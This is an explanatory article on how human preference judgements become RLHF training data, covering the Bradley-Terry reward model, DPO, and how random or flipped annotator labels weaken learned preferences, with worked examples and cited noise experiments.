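# Measuring how informative human feedback is on subjective questions, and what it means for preference data

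## How subjective judgements become training data

Companies train AI language models partly on human opinion. A model writes two or more responses to the same request, and a person, called an annotator, picks the best or rates each one. The records of these judgements are called preference data. After collecting many thousands of them, the company adjusts the model to write more responses like the ones annotators preferred. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

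Many of the questions annotators answer are subjective, such as which of two poems is better or which of two apologies sounds kinder, and nobody can look up the answers. An annotator who read both poems carefully can leave the same record as one who clicked without reading. Researchers in survey methods, economics and machine learning have proposed ways to tell whether a set of such answers is informative when there is nothing to check it against. Judging these proposals requires knowing how training uses an answer and what the answer was supposed to be about.

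The modern form of the technique dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used comparisons of written responses to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between a stage that teaches a model the question-and-answer format and a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference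 training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and judgements of these qualities are subjective.

### From a comparison to a score

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Other developers ask for a graded answer, from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without the option of a tie. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone then reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response. This discards the strength of the preference, so an annotator who was torn contributes the same data as one who was certain.

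Developers fit a reward model to these pairs. A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

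$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that a person picks A. Training then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. The penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all pairs. A gap of about 1 fits best if 73 of every 100 people prefer A, and a gap of zero fits best if they split 50 to 50.

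Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that the observed choices are noisy reflections of it. Lambert calls this a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". The formula cannot distinguish taste from carelessness. If four people in ten choose B, it fits the same gap in strength between the two responses whether those people like a plainer style or were not paying attention.

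### Training the language model on the score

Next, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. Human judgement affects the language model only through these scores, so training also optimises for the reward model's errors.

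Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same objective of high reward with a penalty for drift. For any given reward, that objective has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. They then solved this equation for the reward. The reward of a response turns out to be

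$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. The last term is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels, and one can fit the language model directly to the annotators' choices.

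If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B, the implied reward gap is 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-in-three chance that a person prefers A. This gap is computed from the language model's own probabilities, so the method needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. However, it does not protect against poor feedback, because the annotators' choices enter through the same formula.

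### Questions without an answer key

Ground truth is an independently known correct answer against which one can check a judgement. Arithmetic problems have it, and so do programs that must pass a test. Where ground truth exists, an annotator's accuracy is the share of their answers that match it. Atari games have a score, so Christiano and colleagues could compare training on human choices with training on choices that followed the score exactly. They had no score for the backflip and could only judge the result by eye.

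Lambert gives an example in which there is nothing to check. Two AI models each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and the question is which poem is better. If 60 out of 100 readers prefer the first, the other 40 have not made a mistake. Marking them wrong would require a fact about the poems' merit beyond what readers think of them, and it is doubtful that such a fact exists. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) concede in a footnote to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist where outputs can be judged only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. If the majority's answer were treated as correct, "accuracy" would measure how conventional an annotator's taste is. Chen, Kong and Lu (2021), in *Equal Affection or Random Selection*, start from the premise that no individual's answer can be verified,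 and look for quality in the answers of a group.

Papers on preference training also use the word "accuracy", but for how often a reward model predicts annotators' choices. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. These figures show that preferences carry over from some people to others, but not that the chosen responses were better. A habit common to all the annotators, such as picking the longer response, would raise both numbers. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, because of cost.

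Real comparisons often mix factual and subjective questions. A response can get a date wrong and still be kinder than the other, and the annotator judges both qualities with a single click. An answer key for the date would check only part of that judgement.

### What the answers are supposed to be about

Whether feedback is good depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators, and developers seldom say what that is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

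Annotators may serve as an extension of the designers, answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. Quality then means matching the designers, who can write their own model answers, test annotators on them and overrule anyone who deviates. This gives a subjective question a kind of answer key, which records what one group of people prefers. Coyne thinks that is acceptable for matters such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

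Annotators may instead provide evidence about something that does not depend on the designers. When they judge whether a medication dose is correct, quality means expertise, and agreement among experts is a good sign. Whether a phrase offends people depends on what the community thinks, so quality means having a representative sample of annotators. A 70 to 30 split is then a finding to preserve, and pushing the annotators towards agreement would distort it.

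Under the authority model, annotators settle a question because of who they are, like a small legislature. Coyne proposes this model for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Quality depends mostly on whether annotators are selected fairly and whether the developer honours the result. Dismissing annotators for dissenting would undermine the process.

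The same person can therefore be a bad annotator in one project and a good one in another. OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, and Coyne classes the project as extension. Anthropic, in work from the same year, let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. These classifications are a little too neat, because when Ouyang and colleagues list whose preferences InstructGPT was aligned to, they put the annotators' own first, before the researchers' and the customers'. Coyne also notes that OpenAI's instruction to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left annotators to guess whose standard to apply, and suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

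In all of these cases, feedback needs to be informative, meaning that the answers depend on what respondents think of the thing they were asked about. An annotator who ignores the responses cannot extend the designers' judgement or provide evidence. When feedback matters because of the respondent's authority, a coin-flip vote from a properly selected representative might still count, but it would represent nobody's view. Informativeness is also far from enough, since a doctor who sincerely believes in the wrong dose gives informative feedback about her opinion but bad evidence about the drug. Metz and colleagues, who reviewed 141 papers on human feedback, list informativeness as one of seven qualities, along with others such as precision and unbiasedness.

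### Measuring dependence

"The answers depend on what the respondents think" is a statistical claim, and a small table can make it exact. Suppose we could know what an annotator really thinks. For each pair of responses A and B, the table would list that opinion and the answer the annotator gives.

| | Answers A | Answers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks A is better | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Thinks B is better | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
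| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells give the probability of each combination of opinion and answer, which is their joint distribution. The totals give the distributions of opinion and answer separately. An annotator would produce this table by answering sincerely on 60% of the items and flipping a coin on the rest.

Opinion and answer are independent if knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Each cell then equals its row total times its column total, here 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. An annotator who flipped a coin on every item would have 0.25 in all four cells but the same row and column totals, so the dependence is visible only in the joint distribution.

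Total variation distance measures how far the table is from independence. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells of the two distributions. Each of the four cells here differs from 0.25 by 0.15, so the distance is half of 0.60, or 0.30. It is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Here that event is "the answer matches the opinion", which has a probability of 0.80 in the table and 0.50 under independence.

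Mutual information measures the same departure on a logarithmic scale. For each cell one divides the actual probability by the probability under independence, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the actual probabilities as weights:

$$I = \sum_{\text{cells}} p \,\log_2 \frac{p}{p_{\text{independent}}} = 0.8 \log_2 1.6 + 0.2 \log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the annotator's opinion from seeing their answer. It is zero if the answer is independent of the opinion, and would reach one bit if the annotator always answered sincerely. Chen and colleagues treat it as one of a family of measures that differ in how they define distance from the independent distribution.

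Neither measure detects reversed answers. If the two columns are swapped, so that the annotator usually gives the opposite of the honest answer, the total variation distance is still 0.30 and the mutual information is still 0.28 bits. Someone who knows about the reversal can learn just as much from the annotator, but someone who doesn't will fit a reward model to the wrong preferences.

Nobody can fill in this table for a real annotator, because opinions are private. A usable measure has to replace the rows with something observable, such as another annotator's answer, the same annotator's answer on a second showing, or a guess about how other people will choose. When people have not read the responses or cannot tell them apart, they answer at random, which makes the answers in the table depend less on opinion. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human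 responds at random. Herding, in which answers match because people follow one another or a shared source, can make the observable substitutes agree even though private opinion plays no part. AI suggestions are one such source. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which people shown a model's labels adopted them often enough to shift the overall distribution of answers.

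## What random answers do to a learned preference

The share of random answers may be far higher than the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, and it varies between annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) therefore includes a parameter for how committed an annotator is. In the simplest model of this kind, an annotator with commitment rate η judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest.

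Let p be the share of people who would choose response A over response B if everyone judged with care. A then wins a share p of the careful answers and half of the coin flips, so its share of the recorded choices is

$$q = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac{1}{2} = \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Coin-flip answers move every preference towards an even split, and η is the fraction of the original distance from one half that remains.

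Suppose careful answers favor response A 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and 60% of answers are careful (η = 0.6) while the rest are coin flips. The careful answers contribute 0.54 and the coin flips 0.20, so A is chosen in 74% of the recorded comparisons (q = 0.74). A reward model fits the gap between the two responses' scores to the log-odds of these choices, log(q/(1−q)), so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. An annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response has the same effect as one who flips a coin, provided the software shuffles the order of the responses.

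Random answers weaken strong preferences the most. When η is 0.6, a fifth of all choices go to the worse response at random, so no preference can appear stronger than 80%. A 60% preference appears as 56% and keeps about three fifths of its score gap. A 99% preference appears as 79% and keeps less than a third, so a response that almost everyone would reject looks only moderately bad.

The smaller gap also weakens the effect of training on the language model. In the solution that Rafailov and colleagues started from, training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With β at 1, the careful answers would multiply those odds by nine, and the mixed answers by only about 2.8. A developer could partly compensate by lowering β, the penalty for drifting from the original model. But no single value of β is right for both mild and strong preferences, because random answers shrink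 them by different factors.

Random answers also make a preference harder to detect. When the split is fairly even, the chance error in a share estimated from n comparisons is about 0.5/√n. If random answers multiply the distance from an even split by η, the error has to shrink by the same factor, which takes about 1/η² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at η = 0.6 and 25 times as many at η = 0.2. The increase is larger for a lopsided preference because random answers also make the result more variable. At p = 0.9 and η = 0.6, the factor is nearly 6.

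### When some questions get less care than others

If all questions have the same commitment rate and it is above zero, random answers don't change the order of the preferences. A response that most people prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons, and a stronger preference still looks stronger than a weaker one. With enough data, a reward model would rank the preferences correctly and err only by understating their strength.

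Random answers can change which of two preferences looks stronger when annotators take less care over hard questions. Suppose 90% of people, on reflection, prefer one response to a moral question, but reflection is tiring, so annotators do it only 40% of the time and otherwise answer at random. The recorded share is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. Suppose also that 75% prefer a certain writing style, and everyone judges style carefully because it takes only a second, so the recorded share is 0.75. In log-odds, the moral preference is twice as strong as the style preference (2.20 against 1.10), but the reward model learns it as the weaker one (0.66 against 1.10).

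The error matters when the two qualities conflict. Suppose a response is morally better but written in the less popular style, and its score is the sum of the two effects. Careful people would prefer this response 75% of the time, but the reward model predicts 39%, so training pushes the language model towards the morally worse response in the more popular style. This happens even though no individual preference has changed direction and every annotator who paid attention answered honestly. In this example, the reversal occurs when care on the moral question drops below 62.5%.

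These numbers are invented, but real noise is probably uneven in some way. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that errors in preference data depend on the item, since complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. This is only indirect evidence that people answer hard questions at random, because they can also disagree when they hold different views.

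### Random labels and flipped labels

Experimenters add noise to preference data in two ways, and the percentages they report are not directly comparable. Some replace a share r of the labels with coin flips. Others reverse a share ε of the labels, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Half of the coin flips match the original label, so replacing a share r at random has the same effect as reversing r/2. The commitment rate is 1 − r in the first case and 1 − 2ε in the second.

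In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for direct preference optimization. If a fraction ε of the preference labels is flipped, the model learns the probability p + (1 − 2p)ε instead of p. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.74, the same as when 40% of the labels are chosen by coin flip.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels flipped | Commitment rate η | How a 90% preference looks | Comparisons needed (1/η²) |
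|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.90 | 86% | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 80% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 70% | 4 times |
| 60% | 30% | 0.40 | 66% | 6 times |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.25 | 60% | 16 times |
| 80% | 40% | 0.20 | 58% | 25 times |
| 90% | 45% | 0.10 | 54% | 100 times |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 50% | no number suffices |

"40% noise" can therefore mean a commitment rate of 0.6 or 0.2, and the lower rate requires nine times as much data.

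### Experiments with added noise

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people marked on a seven-level scale which of two responses was better and by how much. They replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training labels with random levels, then trained a reward model on the result, starting from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the model has to give the better response the higher score, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

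| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

With three quarters of the labels random, the reward model kept almost two thirds of its margin over guessing. Drawing a label at random from seven levels is close to flipping a coin, though one level in seven is a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of the labels random matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, a second benchmark they used, but on RewardBench the model lost four points. Small differences in these scores mean little, though. The score on reasoning questions fell to 61.9% with half of the labels random and then rose to 72.4% with three quarters random, and the added noise can hardly have caused that improvement.

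The noise was spread evenly, but it reduced accuracy more on some kinds of questions than on others. With half of the labels random, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.8% on safety questions and from 72.8% to 63.6% on deliberately difficult chat comparisons. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label one level up or down the scale, and accuracy stayed at 84.6%. This change can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into a preference for the other response. Getting the strength slightly wrong on every item therefore did less harm than getting a quarter of the items wrong at random.

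Earlier work had already found that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, which corresponds to η = 0.4. Reward models built on four different language models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The low end of that range is a larger loss than it seems, because guessing already gets half of the answers right, and a model whose best accuracy is 70% would fall to 55%. But in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they kept at least 90%.

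The predicted probabilities changed much more. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predictions clustered around 0.5, as the formula implies they should, since a 90% preference looks like 66% at η = 0.4. Accuracy does not reflect this change because it counts only whether a prediction is on the right side of 50%. The loss of confidence also helped on one dataset, UltraFeedback, where the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086. This suggests that the original reward model had been overconfident.

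In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied how corrupted preference labels affect the final language model. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, so that they knew the "true" preference for every pair, and then corrupted a chosen share of its labels. They used these labels to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and to hold conversations. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the trained model's output to that of the same model before training.

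When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping another ten percent lowered the win rate by less than ten percentage points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% flips, where only one label in ten was informative. With fully random labels, the win rate fell below one half, so training on them was worse than not training.

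Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: flips at a constant rate, more frequent flips when two responses are close in quality, and random errors in the underlying scores. At the same overall rate, all three did about the same harm, so Gao and colleagues concluded that only the rate of noise matters. But none concentrated errors on one subject, such as moral questions, so the experiment does not address the reversal described above.

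Random votes also affect public rankings of chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) imitated "apathetic" voters, who click without caring, by replacing 10% of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose from 39th to 34th place, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed 21st.

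This looks fragile for a commitment rate of 0.9, at which the formula predicts almost no change in order. Chance is the most likely explanation, since one model went up and another went down. With 55,000 votes, the average model has about 1,700, which leaves a chance error of more than one percentage point in its win rate. Models in the middle of a long table may well be closer together than that. The live site had collected about two million votes by October 2024, so its ranking should be steadier. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many real voters are apathetic. On a subjective question, a random vote looks just like a vote from someone with unusual taste, so they suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models instead of judging single votes.

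### Why both "robust" and "fragile" can be true

The amount of training data explains a good part of the disagreement over whether reward models are robust to random labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) flipped 25% of the labels and trained ordinary reward models on two sizes of dataset. With 40,000 comparisons, the flipped labels lowered RewardBench accuracy from 75.7% to 67.5%. With 400,000, they lowered it only from 77.5% to 76.4%.

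These numbers fit the 1/η² rule quite well. At 25% flips, η is 0.5 and each comparison is worth about a quarter of a clean one, so 400,000 noisy comparisons should be about as useful as 100,000 clean ones. Their accuracy, 76.4%, lies between the results for 40,000 and 400,000 clean comparisons. This is only a rough check, since the "clean" data surely had some noise too. The drop in the smaller dataset came mostly from reasoning questions, where accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.0%. Accuracy on easy chat comparisons hardly changed, from 96.1% to 95.9%, because when one response is obviously better, the learned preference can move a long way toward 50% without reversing.

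The rule also explains the bend that Gao and colleagues found. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1.6. Raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies that number by four, and at 50% no amount of data is enough. A dataset of fixed size can therefore easily tolerate a 10% flip rate but will become too small at some rate below 50%.

The effect of random answers also depends on what the experimenter measures. Coin flips leave the direction of each preference intact on average, which is what a reward model's accuracy depends on, but even a few of them weaken the preference and so lower the model's confidence. Rankings of closely matched models depend on small differences, which chance can hide. All of this assumes that the random answers are independent, because errors that many annotators share do not cancel out, however much data there is.

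### How noisy public datasets are

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding labelling errors. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data and flags labels that conflict with the prediction. The noise estimate is the share of labels flagged.

| Dataset | Who judged | Share flagged |
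|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and an AI model | 1.4% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP comes from the discussion site Reddit. If the figures were flip rates, the commitment rate would be 0.22 for HH-RLHF and 0.04 for SHP, so almost all of the answers in SHP would be random.

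It is hard to believe that 47.8% of SHP's labels are random reversals, because no model could then agree with more than about 52% of them. Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier papers, including one for a reward model that disagreed with 26.3% of SHP's labels, and so agreed with about 74%. The same problem arises for HH-RLHF, where AI judges agreed with roughly 70% of the labels but the ceiling would be 61%.

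The likely reason is that Pan and colleagues treat each response separately rather than as half of a comparison. They count 321,600 entries in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons. The model that flags errors has to predict from a single response whether it was the chosen one, so a good response that lost to a better one looks like a labelling error. HelpSteer does not have this problem because people rated its responses individually. The difference between 39% and 3.6% is therefore partly due to format, and does not show that Anthropic's annotators were ten times as careless.

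HH-RLHF may be noisier than most preference datasets. When Shen and colleagues flipped some of its labels, the reward model's predictions moved towards 0.5 faster than on UltraFeedback, which they took as a sign that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with. A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that a dataset is good. Labels from an AI model can be easy to predict because the model is consistent, even if people would disagree with them.

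Another common estimate comes from disagreement with experts. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19 to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were noisy in this sense. If each disagreement were a flipped answer, η would be between 0.26 and 0.62. But careful people also disagree with each other. Where their opinion is split 90 to 10, two of them chosen at random give different answers 18% of the time. On subjective questions, such figures therefore overstate carelessness, and we can't tell by how much without knowing how much real opinions differ.

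### Training losses that allow for noise

Several researchers have tried to correct for noise during training by changing the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The oldest such correction is label smoothing. If the developer thinks a share ε of the labels is wrong, the loss counts each recorded choice with weight 1 − ε and the opposite choice with weight ε. This stops the reward model from becoming very confident about labels that may be mistaken. In Duan and colleagues' experiment with 40,000 comparisons, 25% of them flipped, label smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 67.5% to 74.7%.

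Label smoothing shrinks a preference a second time rather than restoring its strength. With ε = 0.2, a 90% preference that appears as 74% in the data becomes 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 64%. This doesn't lower scores on a benchmark that checks only the direction of the preference.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that removes the shrinkage. They subtract the opposite choice instead of adding it:

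$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded choice}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite choice})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, suppose a careful annotator would have chosen A. The recorded answer is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaged over the two cases, the terms for B cancel, and the coefficients for A add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. This cancels the denominator, leaving the loss for the careful choice. In the running example, the corrected preference is (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26)/0.6 = 0.9.

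The correction cannot recover lost information, though. For a simplified class of language models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the remaining error with n comparisons is at most proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n). Since 1 − 2ε is η, it again takes 1/η² times as many comparisons to keep this bound constant.

The correction also requires the right ε. If the true flip rate is 20% and the developer enters 10%, the corrected preference is 80%, which is too weak. If the developer enters 30%, it is 110%, which is impossible for a probability, and training would push the two scores apart without limit unless something else stopped it. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the flip rate is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking the results on held-out data. Held-out comparisons contain the same noise as the rest, unless they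 have been relabelled more carefully.

Other methods discard suspicious data. Pan and colleagues keep only the labels that fit well with those of similar responses, and they set the share to discard equal to Cleanlab's noise estimate. On HH-RLHF this rule would remove 39% of the data, but that estimate is probably much too high. Liang and colleagues drop the comparisons that their model predicts least well, and the developer must choose how many to drop. They report that win rates fell by no more than 4% even with 40% artificial noise.

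Filtering out surprising labels makes sense if they are mistakes, but on a subjective question they may be minority opinions. If 10% of people sincerely prefer B and the filter removes their answers, the reward model learns that everybody prefers A, a stronger preference than the careful annotators had as a group. The noise experiments would not reveal this, because the researchers who run them count every departure from the original label as an error.

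Some methods do not need a noise rate. Duan and colleagues build the score from a small number of active features, none of which can count negatively, and reach 80.6% on RewardBench with 40,000 comparisons, 25% of them flipped. Their method identifies the preferred response much more accurately than the ordinary reward model does, but a developer still cannot tell from it whether a preference that looks like 74% was really 90%.

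A single noise rate is not enough for that either if care varies between questions. In the example of the moral question and the writing style, the correction of Chowdhury and colleagues with a flip rate of 15%, the average of the two, would raise the moral preference from 66% to 73% and the style preference from 75% to 86%, leaving them in the wrong order. The correction would need a separate rate for each kind of question.

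Developers cannot estimate these rates from the recorded choices alone. A 74% majority could come from a 90% preference and a commitment rate of 0.6, from a unanimous preference and a rate of 0.48, or from careful annotators whose preferences split 74 to 26. A loss function returns whichever preference matches the rate the developer enters. Estimating the rate requires more data, such as answers to repeated items, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses to check annotators' commitment.

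## When an even split carries information and when it does not

A 50 to 50 result is the hardest to interpret because it can arise in two ways. In the formula $q - \tfrac{1}{2} = \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$, the recorded share q equals one half if careful opinion is evenly divided (p = 0.5) or if nobody took any care (η = 0), whatever careful people would have chosen. Collecting more answers doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same split at any sample size.

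Chen and colleagues use two survey questions to show that an even split can have different causes. If half of the respondents say they prefer dogs and half say cats, the split probably reflects a real difference in preference. If they split evenly between realism and liberalism, most of them may not know what the words mean and may have picked one at random. A lopsided result is less ambiguous. When 80% of a large group choose one restaurant chain over another, they can't all have been guessing, because guesses would have split about evenly.

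A reward model would give both options in each question the same score. Equal scores describe the group's opinion correctly for dogs and cats, but for realism and liberalism they could hide a strong preference that people would have if they understood the question.

### Asking for a prediction as well

Chen and colleagues propose asking a second question: "What percentage of people prefer dogs?" Each respondent then gives a choice-prediction pair, made up of their own choice and the share of others they expect to make a given choice. Dog lovers probably predict a higher percentage than cat lovers do. Someone who picked "realism" blindly has no such reason to think it is popular. So if the two camps make different predictions, the even split probably reflects a real division of opinion. Economists had already used such pairs to reward individuals for honest answers, in a scheme called Bayesian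 truth serum, but Chen and colleagues use them to assess a whole group.

They call a group's feedback uninformative if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Choices are uniform, so with N options each has a probability of 1/N.
- Choice and prediction are independent, so knowing what someone chose doesn't help in guessing what they predicted.

Together, these conditions say that for every choice c and every predicted share s,

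$$P(c, s) = \frac{1}{N}\,P(s)$$

With two options, this means half of the people who made any given prediction chose A. If 60 people predicted that 70% of people prefer dogs, about 30 of them should have chosen dogs themselves.

The definition applies to groups, whose members may differ. It cannot identify a careless individual, because each person gives only one choice and one prediction per question, and a single pair cannot show whether choices and predictions are related.

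In reinforcement learning, "informative" often has another meaning. Metz and colleagues use it for how much a piece of feedback improves the reward model, so feedback is usually more informative where the model is uncertain. Feedback can be informative in one sense and not the other. A careful answer that the reward model had already predicted is informative in Chen and colleagues' sense but hardly changes the model. If someone clicks at random on an item the model is uncertain about, the model may change a good deal, but the developer learns nothing about anyone's opinion.

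### Four patterns of answers

Chen and colleagues explain the definition with four distributions. The table below reproduces their patterns with invented numbers, for a group in which each member predicts that either 30% or 70% of people will choose A. Each cell gives the share of the group that made that choice and that prediction.

| Pattern | Chose A, predicted 30% | Chose A, predicted 70% | Chose B, predicted 30% | Chose B, predicted 70% | Feedback |
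|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favorite | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Informative |
| Divided opinion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Informative |
| Guessing, no shared expectation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Uninformative |
| Guessing, A expected to win | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Uninformative |

In the clear-favorite pattern, choice and prediction are independent, but 80% chose A, so the choices are not uniform. In the divided group, which is the dog-and-cat case, each option gets half of the choices, but most people who chose A expect A to be popular and most people who chose B do not.

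Both guessing groups meet the two conditions. Most of the last group think A is popular, perhaps because they have heard the name, but this belief is equally common among those who chose A and those who chose B. A shared belief about other people is therefore not enough to make feedback informative.

### What happens when groups mix

Real groups contain both careful and careless people, so a useful definition has to give sensible results for mixed groups. Chen and colleagues prove two properties.

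The first is stability, which means that a mixture of uninformative groups is still uninformative. In each group, half of the people who made any given prediction chose A, so the same is true of the combined group. For example, mixing the two guessing groups in equal parts gives 0.175 for both choices at a prediction of 30%, and 0.325 for both at 70%.

The second is the additive property, which means that adding an informative group to an uninformative one makes the whole informative. For at least one prediction, the informative group has more people on one side than on the other. The uninformative group, who are guessing, add equal numbers to both sides, so they dilute the imbalance but never remove it.

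Requiring uniform choices keeps the measure stable. A measure based only on whether choice and prediction are independent, such as mutual information, could rise when guessers join. It would count both the clear-favorite group and the guessers who expect A to win as uninformative, because choice and prediction are independent within each group. But in an equal mixture of the two groups, choice and prediction are related: 71% of those who predicted 30% chose A, compared with only 62% of those who predicted 70%.

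The two properties don't cover mixtures of two informative groups, whose feedback can cancel out when combined. Suppose 80% of one town prefers A, 80% of another equally large town prefers B, and the predictions have the same distribution in both towns and are unrelated to anyone's own choice. The combined feedback is then uninformative, even though each town's feedback is informative on its own. This is unlikely, because people in the first town would normally see more A supporters and so predict more support for A.

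### What the definition assumes about people

Using the definition to tell guessing from real division requires three assumptions:

1. People who are guessing choose each option equally often.
2. Their predictions don't depend on which option they happened to choose.
3. When informed people disagree, their predictions lean towards their own choices.

If the first two assumptions hold, guessers alone cannot produce a lopsided result or a link between choice and prediction, so either one is evidence that somebody had an opinion. The third assumption is needed to conclude from an even split with no such link that people were guessing, because if it fails, informed people will look like guessers.

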